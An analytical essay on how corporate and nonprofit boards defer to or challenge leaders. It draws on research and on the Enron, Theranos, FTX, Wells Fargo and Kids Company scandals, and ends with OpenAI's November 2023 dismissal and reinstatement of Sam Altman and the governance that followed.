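Weber and Wiersema (2017), in *Dismissing a Tarnished CEO?*, theorise that a chief executive's good reputation could outweigh poor financial results. This halo leads people to interpret ambiguous information in the leader's favour and to blame outside events when things go wrong. Their example is Jeff Immelt, who became chief executive of General Electric in 2001. By August 2015, GE's investors had lost 33% while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had returned 92%, yet no major shareholder had publicly criticised him. He had a fine record from running GE's medical business, and people blamed his predecessor and the financial crisis for the poor returns.

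Boards can also act against a chief executive despite good financial results. Weber and Wiersema describe how the French drug company Sanofi dismissed its chief executive, Chris Viehbacher, because directors felt he did not discuss his strategy with them openly, even though investors supported it. Single cases like this prove little, but this one shows that a board can enforce a standard other than profit when its members have themselves seen it broken.

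### When profit is not the yardstick

Much less is known about how the boards of nonprofits and public benefit corporations oversee their leaders. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes PEERS, a small Denver charity that wanted the city to legalize needle exchanges in the 1990s to prevent the spread of HIV. When the city council refused, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, and seven other board members were uncomfortable with this but sat through months of planning meetings without objecting. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," Seawell said. When she finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed.

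PEERS is only an anecdote, but it closely resembles the nine-person example, and the moral mission plausibly made people even less willing to speak up. Seawell found the arguments for acting "really compelling", and someone who opposed the plan might have seemed to care less about people dying of AIDS. Speaking up also did damage, because the quarrel that followed began the charity's collapse.

Directors may feel more pressure to defer to a founder who chose them. They may feel that they owe the founder their seats, and if the founder can replace them, objecting may end their influence. But directors who know one another well may be better at detecting doubts they share, if Westphal and Bednar's result applies to them. It is unclear from the evidence which effect is stronger. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal freedom to refuse a profitable plan, but they won't necessarily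 use it.

The larger difficulty in applying this research to a safety mission is that all of it relies on a measure of financial performance. The directors in Westphal and Bednar's study began to doubt the strategy because they could see in the accounts that their companies were doing badly. The chief executives in Hubbard's sample lost their jobs more often after the share price fell. An executive can explain away a bad year, but the company must keep reporting its results, and the explanations become less convincing after several bad years.

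Directors get no such reading from a mission to prevent catastrophe. If a careful AI company runs a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year and a reckless one runs a 1% risk, the careful company has a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the reckless one has a 90% chance. After ten such years, a director who initially thought her company was equally likely to be either kind should be only about 52% confident that it is the careful kind.

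Without a standard for judging results, directors have less reason to form doubts, and a director with doubts has no bad result to cite when raising them. The lack of a standard also leaves more room for pluralistic ignorance, which, as Simply Psychology notes, can explain inaction only when the situation is ambiguous.

Profit is an imperfect measure of success even for ordinary companies. In *Boards in Informational Governance*, Stevelman and Haan (2020) argue that boards can no longer treat share prices as a sufficient measure either. Hambrick and his co-authors include on their list of failures the widespread ignorance of risk in the mid-2000s, when many banks reported healthy profits from investments that later ruined them. Profits could mislead directors of a safety-focused AI company in a similar way. A risky launch might bring in a lot of money, and if Hubbard's result applies, a chief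 executive with good returns and a good reputation would be most secure in the job.

Directors can watch for other signs, such as failed tests, near misses and missed deadlines for safety work. Hubbard suggested to Hardy that boards spell out their social goals in the chief executive's contract, so that the executive would still get credit for meeting them in a bad year. A board could do the same with safety goals and use them to hold the executive to account in a good year. But these goals would measure whether the company had kept its promises, not whether it had made a catastrophe less likely, which is harder to observe. And the directors would still depend on the chief executive's staff for most of the measurements.

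## Corporate scandals in which leaders invoked a higher purpose

Investigators of a corporate scandal can read the minutes, search the emails and question directors under oath, so they can learn far more than survey researchers can about who knew what and who objected. The leaders of Enron, Theranos, FTX and the British charity Kids Company all claimed to serve a purpose beyond making money. The important facts in each case are what purpose the leader claimed, what the directors knew and did, who objected and why, and what ended the silence.

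People also keep quiet at companies without a higher purpose, so silence alone doesn't show that a purpose made people deferential. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, is a useful comparison because its leaders claimed no grand moral mission.

### Wells Fargo: silence without a moral mission

Wells Fargo's leaders wanted every customer to hold many of the bank's products and set demanding sales targets for branch staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, the bank pushed thousands of workers to open as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had never authorized. In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into these practices.

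The directors say they learned only then that the bank had dismissed 5,300 employees over five years in connection with the practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Four of them oversaw an inquiry in which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. They published the results as Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* quotes the finding that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information". She had kept the number of dismissals from the board. The inquiry faulted John Stumpf, the chief executive, for being "too slow to investigate or critically challenge" the sales practices, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017).

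The directors had an obvious interest in concluding that managers had withheld information from them. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critique published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw the inquiry. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on branch staff in December 2013, nearly three years before the settlement, and any director who read the article could have asked how many people the bank was dismissing.

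Some employees objected. The bank dismissed one manager who had reported suspected fraud, and in 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered it to pay that manager about $5.4 million. The bank contested the order. But it took outsiders to make the misconduct public. Journalists reported on it first, then the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in 2015, and finally federal regulators acted.

At Wells Fargo, sales targets, fear of dismissal and a senior manager who disliked bad news were enough to keep people quiet and leave the board poorly informed for years, without any noble cause. To show that a moral mission adds to these pressures, a case would need evidence that people trusted the leader or excused misconduct because of the mission.

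### Enron: believers and well-paid directors

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used hundreds of complicated deals, many with affiliated companies, to make its finances look better than they were. Its leaders' stated purpose was grandiose rather than charitable. They told staff they were transforming business, and hung a banner at the entrance saying Enron would become the world's leading company.

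Tourish and Vatcha argue in *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron* that Enron resembled a cult in its charismatic leaders, its all-embracing vision, a recruitment process that worked like a religious conversion, and a common culture that punished dissent. Job candidates faced eight interviewers in succession with one ten-minute break. Enron reviewed its staff twice a year in a process known as "rank and yank", which put 15% of them in the lowest category, and most of these soon left. Anyone who questioned the accounts risked being transferred or losing a bonus, and a former manager described an unwritten rule of "no bad news".

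This account relies heavily on books by former employees. People who worked at a disgraced company have a reason to remember that nobody there could think clearly, and a researcher looking for signs of a cult will find some in most ambitious companies. Bonuses and fear of dismissal also explain much of the employees' silence, as they do at Wells Fargo. Tourish and Vatcha acknowledge that cult members usually give up their money and possessions, whereas Enron paid its staff well.

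Two pieces of the evidence on Enron date from before its collapse, so hindsight is less of a problem. In a 1995 survey, many employees were uncomfortable saying what they thought. In 1997 an advertising agency interviewed staff and concluded that Enron was a company of "believers" who had intense faith in its leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, and thought they were doing good by opening new markets. Together, the findings suggest that devotion and fear can exist in the same workforce, but they don't establish that faith in the leaders caused the discomfort.

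Enron's directors were experienced, and several understood accounting and finance well. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on staff interviews with 13 past and present directors and a review of over a million pages of documents. The directors described their relations as harmonious and could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. They trusted the senior managers, did not make a practice of meeting without them, and usually finished a full board meeting within two hours.

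The Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's collapse listed more than a dozen incidents that should have worried the company's board. In February 1999 Enron's auditors, Arthur Andersen, gave the board's audit committee a one-page summary that rated several accounting practices as high-risk. Nobody on the committee objected or asked for a second opinion. The board later allowed Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, to run investment funds that did business with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. Executives received almost $750 million in cash bonuses for a year in which Enron's net income was $975 million, and apparently nobody on the compensation committee had added the bonuses up.

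All 13 directors denied failing in their duties. They said managers and auditors had concealed the problems, and they were partly right. In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and the directors say Andersen never told them of its concerns. It is also unclear how plainly Andersen had warned them in 1999. The lead auditor wrote in notes for that year's meeting that many of Enron's practices "push limits". A colleague confirmed through a lawyer that the committee had discussed this, but the committee never received the notes, and its chairman did not recall hearing the phrase.

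Money may explain the directors' deference better than belief in Enron's vision. Enron valued each director's pay in 2000 at about $350,000, more than twice the average at large American companies. Most of the outside directors had other financial ties to Enron, such as consulting fees or donations to institutions where they worked. Their trust in Lay and his managers resembles moral naivety in charities, but the directors trusted the managers' competence as well as their integrity.

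Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president and former Andersen auditor, found the problem in the summer of 2001 while reviewing assets Enron might sell. Enron had supposedly protected some of them against losses through deals with entities called Raptors, which owed Enron more than $700 million. But the Raptors were backed by Enron's own shares, so Enron's shareholders would bear the loss.

Watkins testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives in 2002 that colleagues explained this to her "with no concern in their voice". Most seemed to think some accounting rule allowed it. A few people had complained about Fastow's partnerships, so some of the apparent calm may have been pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their doubts because they think no one else shares them. But many employees may have had no doubts, because they assumed the experts had checked.

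Watkins did not confront Skilling, by then the chief executive, because she thought she would lose her job and achieve nothing. When he suddenly resigned in August 2001, she wrote anonymously to Lay and then met him for just over half an hour. Lay ordered an inquiry by a law firm that had worked on many of the deals, although she had asked him not to use it. The firm agreed not to question the accounting and found only a cosmetic problem. Watkins testified that Fastow wanted her fired. Tourish and Vatcha report that Lay asked lawyers whether there were grounds to fire her.

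Her motives were mixed, but they do not seem to have included Enron's grand vision. As an accountant, she objected that a company must not use its own shares to avoid reporting a loss. In a memo quoted by Fox News (2015), she also worried that her eight years at Enron "will be worth nothing on my resume" and advised Lay to "clean up quietly, if possible". In a later memo, she blamed other executives and wrote as if Lay's reputation could still be saved. Her loyalty may help explain why she went to him and not to a regulator. The silence ended that October, when journalists began to reveal the partnerships and Enron had to reduce its reported equity by $1.2 billion.

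### Theranos: the same promise, believed by a director and his grandson

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. She promised cheap, convenient tests that needed only a few drops of blood from a finger and would detect diseases early enough to treat them. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion by 2014, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Holmes with fraud in 2018. Its case summary, *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, alleges that the company's own analyser could complete only a small number of tests. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

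Theranos's board at various times included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, the former senators Bill Frist and Sam Nunn, and James Mattis, a Marine general. Few of the directors knew much about laboratory testing. Shultz was an early champion of the company and told Mattis about its products, according to Courthouse News. The Press Herald reports that before Mattis joined the board, he had pushed for the armed forces to use the technology, although military officials had flagged problems with the company's approach. Directors such as Shultz and Mattis had already vouched for Elizabeth Holmes, so if they had found a serious flaw, they would have had to admit that they had misjudged her.

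The directors would also have found it hard to remove Holmes. The SEC's complaint (2018) describes her as both chief executive and chair of the board, and she held a majority of the shareholders' votes until the settlement, so she could have replaced directors who opposed her. This makes it hard to tell how much they deferred because of the mission and how much because of her voting power.

An earlier, less famous Theranos board came closer to stopping Elizabeth Holmes. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the directors decided in 2008 to replace her as chief executive after hearing that revenue forecasts were exaggerated, but she met with them and talked them out of it.

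Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, and Erika Cheung were among the people who did most to expose Theranos. Both were in their first jobs after university and had joined because they admired what the company promised to do for patients. They found that it was still giving patients results even though its machines were failing quality checks. In 2014 Tyler Shultz wrote to Holmes about this and got a scornful reply from her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. He and Cheung both resigned that year. They also told George Shultz about the problems, but he believed Holmes over his grandson. Cheung and Tyler Shultz have since said they worried that patients might receive wrong results.

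These two employees used the mission as a standard for judging the leader. It helped that the breach was concrete, since an employee can see that a machine has failed a check and that a patient is about to receive its result. They also had less to lose, at least at first, than a senior executive with a fortune in shares. Theranos's lawyers later pursued Tyler Shultz, and his parents spent several hundred thousand dollars on legal fees.

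George Shultz and his grandson seem to have believed in the same promise, but the grandson had seen the test results, while Shultz relied mainly on Holmes. One family is very little evidence, but the contrast suggests that a mission may embolden people who can see a breach for themselves and reassure people who can't. Most directors of a technical company, like Shultz, can't easily check what its leaders tell them.

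The silence ended when Tyler Shultz and Cheung went outside the company. Shultz became a source for Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015. According to Fortune (2018), the article revealed, among other things, that Theranos was running at least some of its tests on competitors' machines. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator, which sent inspectors. In March 2018, when the SEC announced its fraud charges, the company's independent directors still said they looked forward to "advancing its technology".

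### FTX: a giving pledge and hardly any board

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, said he wanted to make a great deal of money so he could give it away. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He funded causes including preventing pandemics and reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, and his companies invested in Anthropic. FTX had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' money, and the exchange failed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their funds. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

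John Ray, who had worked on the aftermath of Enron, became chief executive of FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He understood that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Bankman-Fried controlled all the main businesses, and as far as Ray knew, no outside investor owned more than 2% of any of them. Supervisors approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat. Bankman-Fried often used self-deleting messages and encouraged staff to do the same.

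Ray wrote this within a week of taking over, when his inquiry had barely begun. But if directors never met, the main problem was that Bankman-Fried had largely avoided having a board that could test his judgment, not that directors deferred to it. Ray also thought that many employees, including some senior executives, did not know that money was missing, so we can't infer much about employees' idealism from the fact that most stayed silent.

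LedgerX, a subsidiary supervised by a US regulator, differed from the rest of the group. Bankman-Fried did not directly control its digital assets, and it appeared to be solvent. It had the same ultimate owner and professed purpose as the other companies, so outside supervision may explain the difference. However, FTX had bought LedgerX as an existing business, and the controls LedgerX already had may have survived the purchase.

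There is some evidence that the purpose helped to excuse the fraud. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried judged actions by their overall consequences and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted that approach. She said that working with him had made her more willing to do both. Her account describes a clear case of moral justification. But Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to emphasize his influence on her. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried himself had agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics was mostly a front, though he said that some of it wasn't.

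Some people with the same ideals had objected years earlier. In 2018, before FTX existed, a group of Alameda's staff left after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. Tara Mac Aulay, an Alameda co-founder who left with them, later said their reasons included his approach to risk and business ethics. Their exit had the effect Hirschman described, removing some of the people most likely to object to what came next. Nothing stopped Bankman-Fried until November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's finances and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money.

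### Kids Company: how hindsight affects findings of deference

Camila Batmanghelidjh founded Kids Company in London in 1996 to help deprived children, and became its chief executive and public face. The charity depended heavily on government grants and repeatedly ran short of cash. It closed in August 2015, days after the media reported that police were investigating allegations of abuse at the charity. The police later found no evidence of a crime.

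The most formal objection on record came from outside the charity. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, refused to approve a £3 million grant on his own authority because he doubted it would be good value for money. Ministers ordered him to pay it. The charity's cause and its founder's reputation may have made people outside its board, as well as on it, reluctant to refuse it money.

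In 2016 a committee of MPs published a report on the trustees, or unpaid directors, of the charity Kids Company. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Kids Company* calls the report "particularly damning". The MPs concluded that the trustees had failed to act on repeated warnings about the charity's finances. They also thought the trustees knew too little about its kind of work to properly question the decisions of its founder, Batmanghelidjh. On this account, the board clearly deferred to an admired founder.

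The Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, then asked the High Court to ban the trustees and Batmanghelidjh from serving as company directors. The only allegation, according to Stone King, was that they had caused or allowed the charity to operate an unsustainable business model; nobody alleged dishonesty. Mrs Justice Falk dismissed the case, as the High Court's summary of her judgment, *Re Keeping Kids Company* (2021), records. She rejected the claim about the business model and, according to Birketts, the claim that Batmanghelidjh had so much authority that she was in effect a director. The trustees' law firm, Bates Wells, quotes her calling them "highly impressive and dedicated". She also found that the charity might have survived if the abuse allegations had never surfaced.

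The MPs wanted to know what had gone wrong, while the judge had to decide whether the defendants were unfit to manage a company, which is much harder to prove. A later inquiry by the Charity Commission, the regulator, found mismanagement. Mondaq suggests that mismanagement was probably a lower threshold than unfitness, but still calls the disagreement surprising. New Square Chambers' *Directors Disqualification Case in a Charity Context* (2021) notes that courts have also long been lenient with honest charity trustees. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that the trustees challenged Batmanghelidjh as often as they should have.

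The charity's collapse does not necessarily mean that its trustees were deferential. The MPs reported within six months of the closure, already knowing that the charity had failed. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome of an episode made people think it had been more predictable.

Suppose a charity runs out of money every spring and a donor rescues it each time. In the tenth year, the trustees vote to carry on as before. They will look calm and experienced if the donor pays again but servile if the donor refuses, even though they cast the same votes on the same information in both cases.

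Hindsight also affects the case against Enron's directors. The Senate subcommittee listed the warnings on a single chart, but the directors received them over three years among many other papers. A warning is better evidence of deference if an investigator can show that it was alarming when it arrived. The auditors' high-risk ratings come closer to meeting that test than the later fall in Enron's share price does.

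### What the cases have in common, and what they leave out

| Case | Purpose the leader claimed | What directors knew and did | Who objected, and apparent motive | What ended the silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wells Fargo | Selling more products to each customer | Say managers hid the number of dismissals; missed public warning signs | Individual employees; motives mostly unclear | Journalists, a city lawsuit and regulators |
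| Enron | Transforming business and becoming the world's leading company | Received warnings and approved risky arrangements | Watkins; professional standards, loyalty and her own career | Press reports and corrected accounts |
| Theranos | Cheap tests that catch disease early | Trusted Holmes, who could outvote other shareholders | Tyler Shultz and Cheung; patients' safety | A newspaper and laboratory inspectors |
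| FTX | Earning money to give away | Many companies in the group never held a board meeting | Alameda staff in 2018; ethics and risk | A leak and a rush of withdrawals |
| Kids Company | Helping deprived children | Disputed; MPs blamed the trustees and a court cleared them | A senior civil servant; value for money | Abuse allegations and the loss of funding |

No board in the table ended the silence, including Wells Fargo's, so a mission can't be the general explanation. Most of the obstacles directors faced were ordinary: information that came mainly from managers, fees they might lose, or a founder with enough votes to replace them. The best evidence that a mission contributed is Ellison's testimony about FTX and George Shultz's readiness to believe Holmes over his own grandson. Among employees, the mission seems to have encouraged Tyler Shultz and Cheung to object, and perhaps some of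 those who left Alameda.

The central weakness of this evidence is that a case becomes a scandal only if nobody stops the problem in time. For example, executives might start to mislead customers at 100 companies with a moral mission and 100 without one. If insiders stop it early at 90 of the companies with a mission but only 60 of the others, the public will hear about 10 scandals at companies with a mission and 40 at companies without one. Someone who studies the 10 closely may find admiring directors and ignored warnings in every one and conclude that missions silence people, even though the mission in this example made insiders much more likely to challenge the deception early.

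Counting scandals would not solve the problem in practice, because a researcher would also need to know how many mission-driven companies there are and how often executives at each kind of company start doing something wrong. Hypocrisy also makes a better story than greed alone, so journalists and academics probably pay more attention to scandals at companies that promised to do good.

Near misses would be more informative than scandals. If the directors of Theranos had gone through with replacing Holmes in 2008, few people would now remember the company, and nobody studying scandals would count the episode as a success for its board. A fairer study might take every risky product launch that a set of boards considered over ten years and record who objected before the outcome was known, though few companies would open their minutes for this.

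Scandals can still disprove sweeping claims. Believing in a mission doesn't always keep people quiet, as Tyler Shultz and Cheung show, or make them vigilant, as George Shultz shows.

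## How boards at OpenAI and Anthropic have used the safety mission

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, a successful chief executive, before any outsider forced them to, which no board in those scandals had done. Five days later he was back and most of the directors had lost their seats. Both the directors who removed him and the staff who demanded his return appealed to the mission. Elon Musk later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose, and several of the people involved have described the episode under oath because of that suit.

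### Five days in November

The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out.

| Day | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chair. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
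| Saturday 18 November | Staff start working for Altman's return. On this day or the next, directors hold a call with Anthropic about a merger. |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. |
| Monday 20 November | Staff threaten in a letter to quit. By the end of the day 747 of 770 have signed, including Sutskever. |
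| Tuesday 21 November | Late at night, OpenAI agrees to take Altman back under a new board. |

When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's removal, the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. The directors added that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and that it needed new leadership.

Some board members had doubted Altman for a long time. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought it unfeasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had a convenient excuse (Fortune, 2024). One of her complaints was that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman has replied that ChatGPT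 was a low-key research release, based on a model that had been available for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical check of her claims, accepts that this complaint is true but does not consider it evidence of clear misconduct, because nobody has shown that the board had asked to hear about such releases.

The board was therefore deferential for at least a year, for reasons that look ordinary. Sutskever knew he lacked the votes, and a series of small incidents with innocent explanations is hard to act on. This changed when people shared their concerns. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his, according to Fortune (2026). In her 2024 interview, she said that two executives then described experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". Pluralistic ignorance ends in roughly this way,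 although here the doubters had also been right to think they would lose a vote.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He did not check the claims with the other people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. One section, on safety, alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety board. Sutskever admits that he never asked the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and still does not know whether the model went through the review.

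Murati has since given a first-hand account of what seems to be the same incident. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified at the trial that a board could not accept such conduct if Musk's lawyers proved it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the testimony came two and a half years after OpenAI's staff had asked the board for specific facts.

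Sutskever now says the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. It was also secret. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has said the directors told almost nobody but their lawyers, for similar reasons. The fear was reasonable, as the next five days showed, but because of the secrecy the directors could not test their evidence or prepare anyone for the decision.

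### One mission, two conclusions

After Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives met the directors. As Sutskever remembers it, the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with the mission, and Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted her remark in their letter and accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full.

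The charter supports Toner's position. Its promise to help a rival in some circumstances implies that OpenAI's survival is only a means of benefiting humanity. Her position is close to what Vandekerckhove and Commers call rational loyalty, which is loyalty to an organization's stated purpose and not to the organization itself. The executives relied on the last premise of the founding argument, that only developers at the front have much influence. If that is right, a company that collapses has also failed at its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. The mission statement contains no criteria for deciding which circumstances are extreme enough.

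At least some directors may have done more than mention the idea in a meeting. Sutskever testified that Anthropic discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership, that he was very unhappy about it, and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. In a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other directors supported a merger.

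The mission could again support opposing positions at the 2026 trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Sutskever told the court, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). People could use that statement to defend the restructuring Musk was attacking, or could equally have used it to defend Toner.

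In 2023 the mission probably emboldened OpenAI's directors. Three of the four who voted to remove the chief executive held no shares, and they removed him while the company was growing dramatically. The boards that Hubbard and his colleagues studied tended to keep executives who delivered good returns. But the mission also gave employees terms in which to justify a revolt. A huge number of them signed a letter of dissent against the board, which was responsible for checking the chief executive.

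### Why almost everyone signed

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed the staff letter. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Nobody seriously doubts that most of the staff signed, but what they meant by signing is less clear.

The OpenAI staff who signed the letter threatening to resign wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone, so they risked much less than people who quit without another job. But the job offers can't have started the campaign to bring Altman back, because staff were already working on it on Saturday night, a day before Microsoft announced that it would hire him.

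Money fits the timing better. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. If current staff had sold all of those shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, although former employees and other investors could sell too. By the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or to fetch less. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track once Altman returned. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a strong reason to want him back. But a mass move to Microsoft would have wrecked the value of those shares, so money explains the letter only if the signers expected the board to give in or Microsoft to make up their losses.

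Sutskever signed the staff letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He had wanted Altman gone for a year and had written 52 pages on why. He wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to "reunite the company", and he later testified that he had not been worried about his shares. His signature is weak evidence of why the other 746 signed, but it shows that a person could sign while believing that Altman was a liar. Loyalty to Altman would explain why the staff demanded his return as well as the board's resignation, but so would a belief that OpenAI could not survive without him. Noam Brown, a research scientist who also signed, argued that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", which could be true whether or not Altman deserved his job.

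The staff wrote of "our mission" three times, but the remedy they proposed was to join a Microsoft subsidiary that would have had no charter and no nonprofit board above it. If the mission had been their main motive, they would probably have shown more interest in who would oversee Altman afterwards, though some may have believed that their research would serve humanity wherever they did it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few who did not sign the staff's letter, did show that interest. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner agreed the old board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for the new one to be independent. The objection is slightly unfair because the staff did ask for two "lead independent directors", though they also suggested who these might be.

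The staff's most concrete complaint was that the board did not explain itself. They had repeatedly asked for specific facts and received no written evidence, although the directors had Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which may be why nobody prepared a case for them. No one can know whether the memo would have changed their minds. Much of it was second-hand, and Murati, its main source, later denied through her lawyer that she had supported the dismissal.

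Toner also cites fear. She says employees heard early on that the only options were Altman's unconditional return or the company's destruction, and that many had seen him retaliate against critics. She has an obvious interest in discounting the letter, but Aschenbrenner also reported pressure to sign. Everyone could also watch the list of signatures grow. An early version had nearly 500 names, so the last 250 or so signers were deciding whether to be conspicuously absent from a list that most of their colleagues had joined, which makes their signatures very weak evidence of what they privately thought.

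Fear that the company would collapse is the motive that fits the most evidence. People with shares to sell, people who loved their team, believers in the mission and Sutskever himself could all have shared that fear, and the board had given them no evidence to weigh against it. A single public letter isn't enough to determine how much belief in the mission added. A secret ballot with separate questions about the board and Altman would have helped, as would comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent hires who had none.

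### The outside review

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale to investigate, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman. The directors acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

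This last phrase does not rule out valid grounds for dismissal, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to. The summary also contains no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. The finding about safety does not contradict Toner, who says that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors may be unable to trust what they are told about safety even if no particular product worries them. McCauley did not oppose commercial growth. At the trial, OpenAI used recorded testimony from her and Murati to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary, as The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

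Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had given few specifics and had kept the investigation report from employees, the press and the public. Taylor and Summers replied that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first act was to commission the investigation. Companies usually keep internal investigations private, and the old board had given its own staff no specifics either.

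But Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, says that the review never produced a written report. If so, the lack of a report matters more than the secrecy. The 2024 evaluation of Toner's interview gave some weight to the fact that at least five directors had presumably read the report and still backed Altman. Without a written report, they could have heard at most a briefing, and a director who joined later would have nothing to check.

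The trial added some details missing from the summary. Former directors and a former safety employee testified about Altman's honesty, and one of them described "a toxic culture of lying", as Swift (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

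### OpenAI's board since the crisis

The new board had experience, since Taylor had run large technology companies and Summers had been US Treasury secretary. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, leaving only D'Angelo (Fortune, 2023), and Altman regained his own seat in March 2024. Shear said the settlement had "maximized safety", but it probably made challenging the chief executive riskier for anyone considering it. Westphal and Khanna found that directors who have been shunned for challenging management are less likely to do it again, and losing a board seat was a far more public punishment than shunning.

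OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and added three directors with experience running or advising big organizations. The hotline makes it a little easier to raise a concern, but it would not have solved the problem of 2023, when two senior executives had long been unwilling to speak to directors even though they could.

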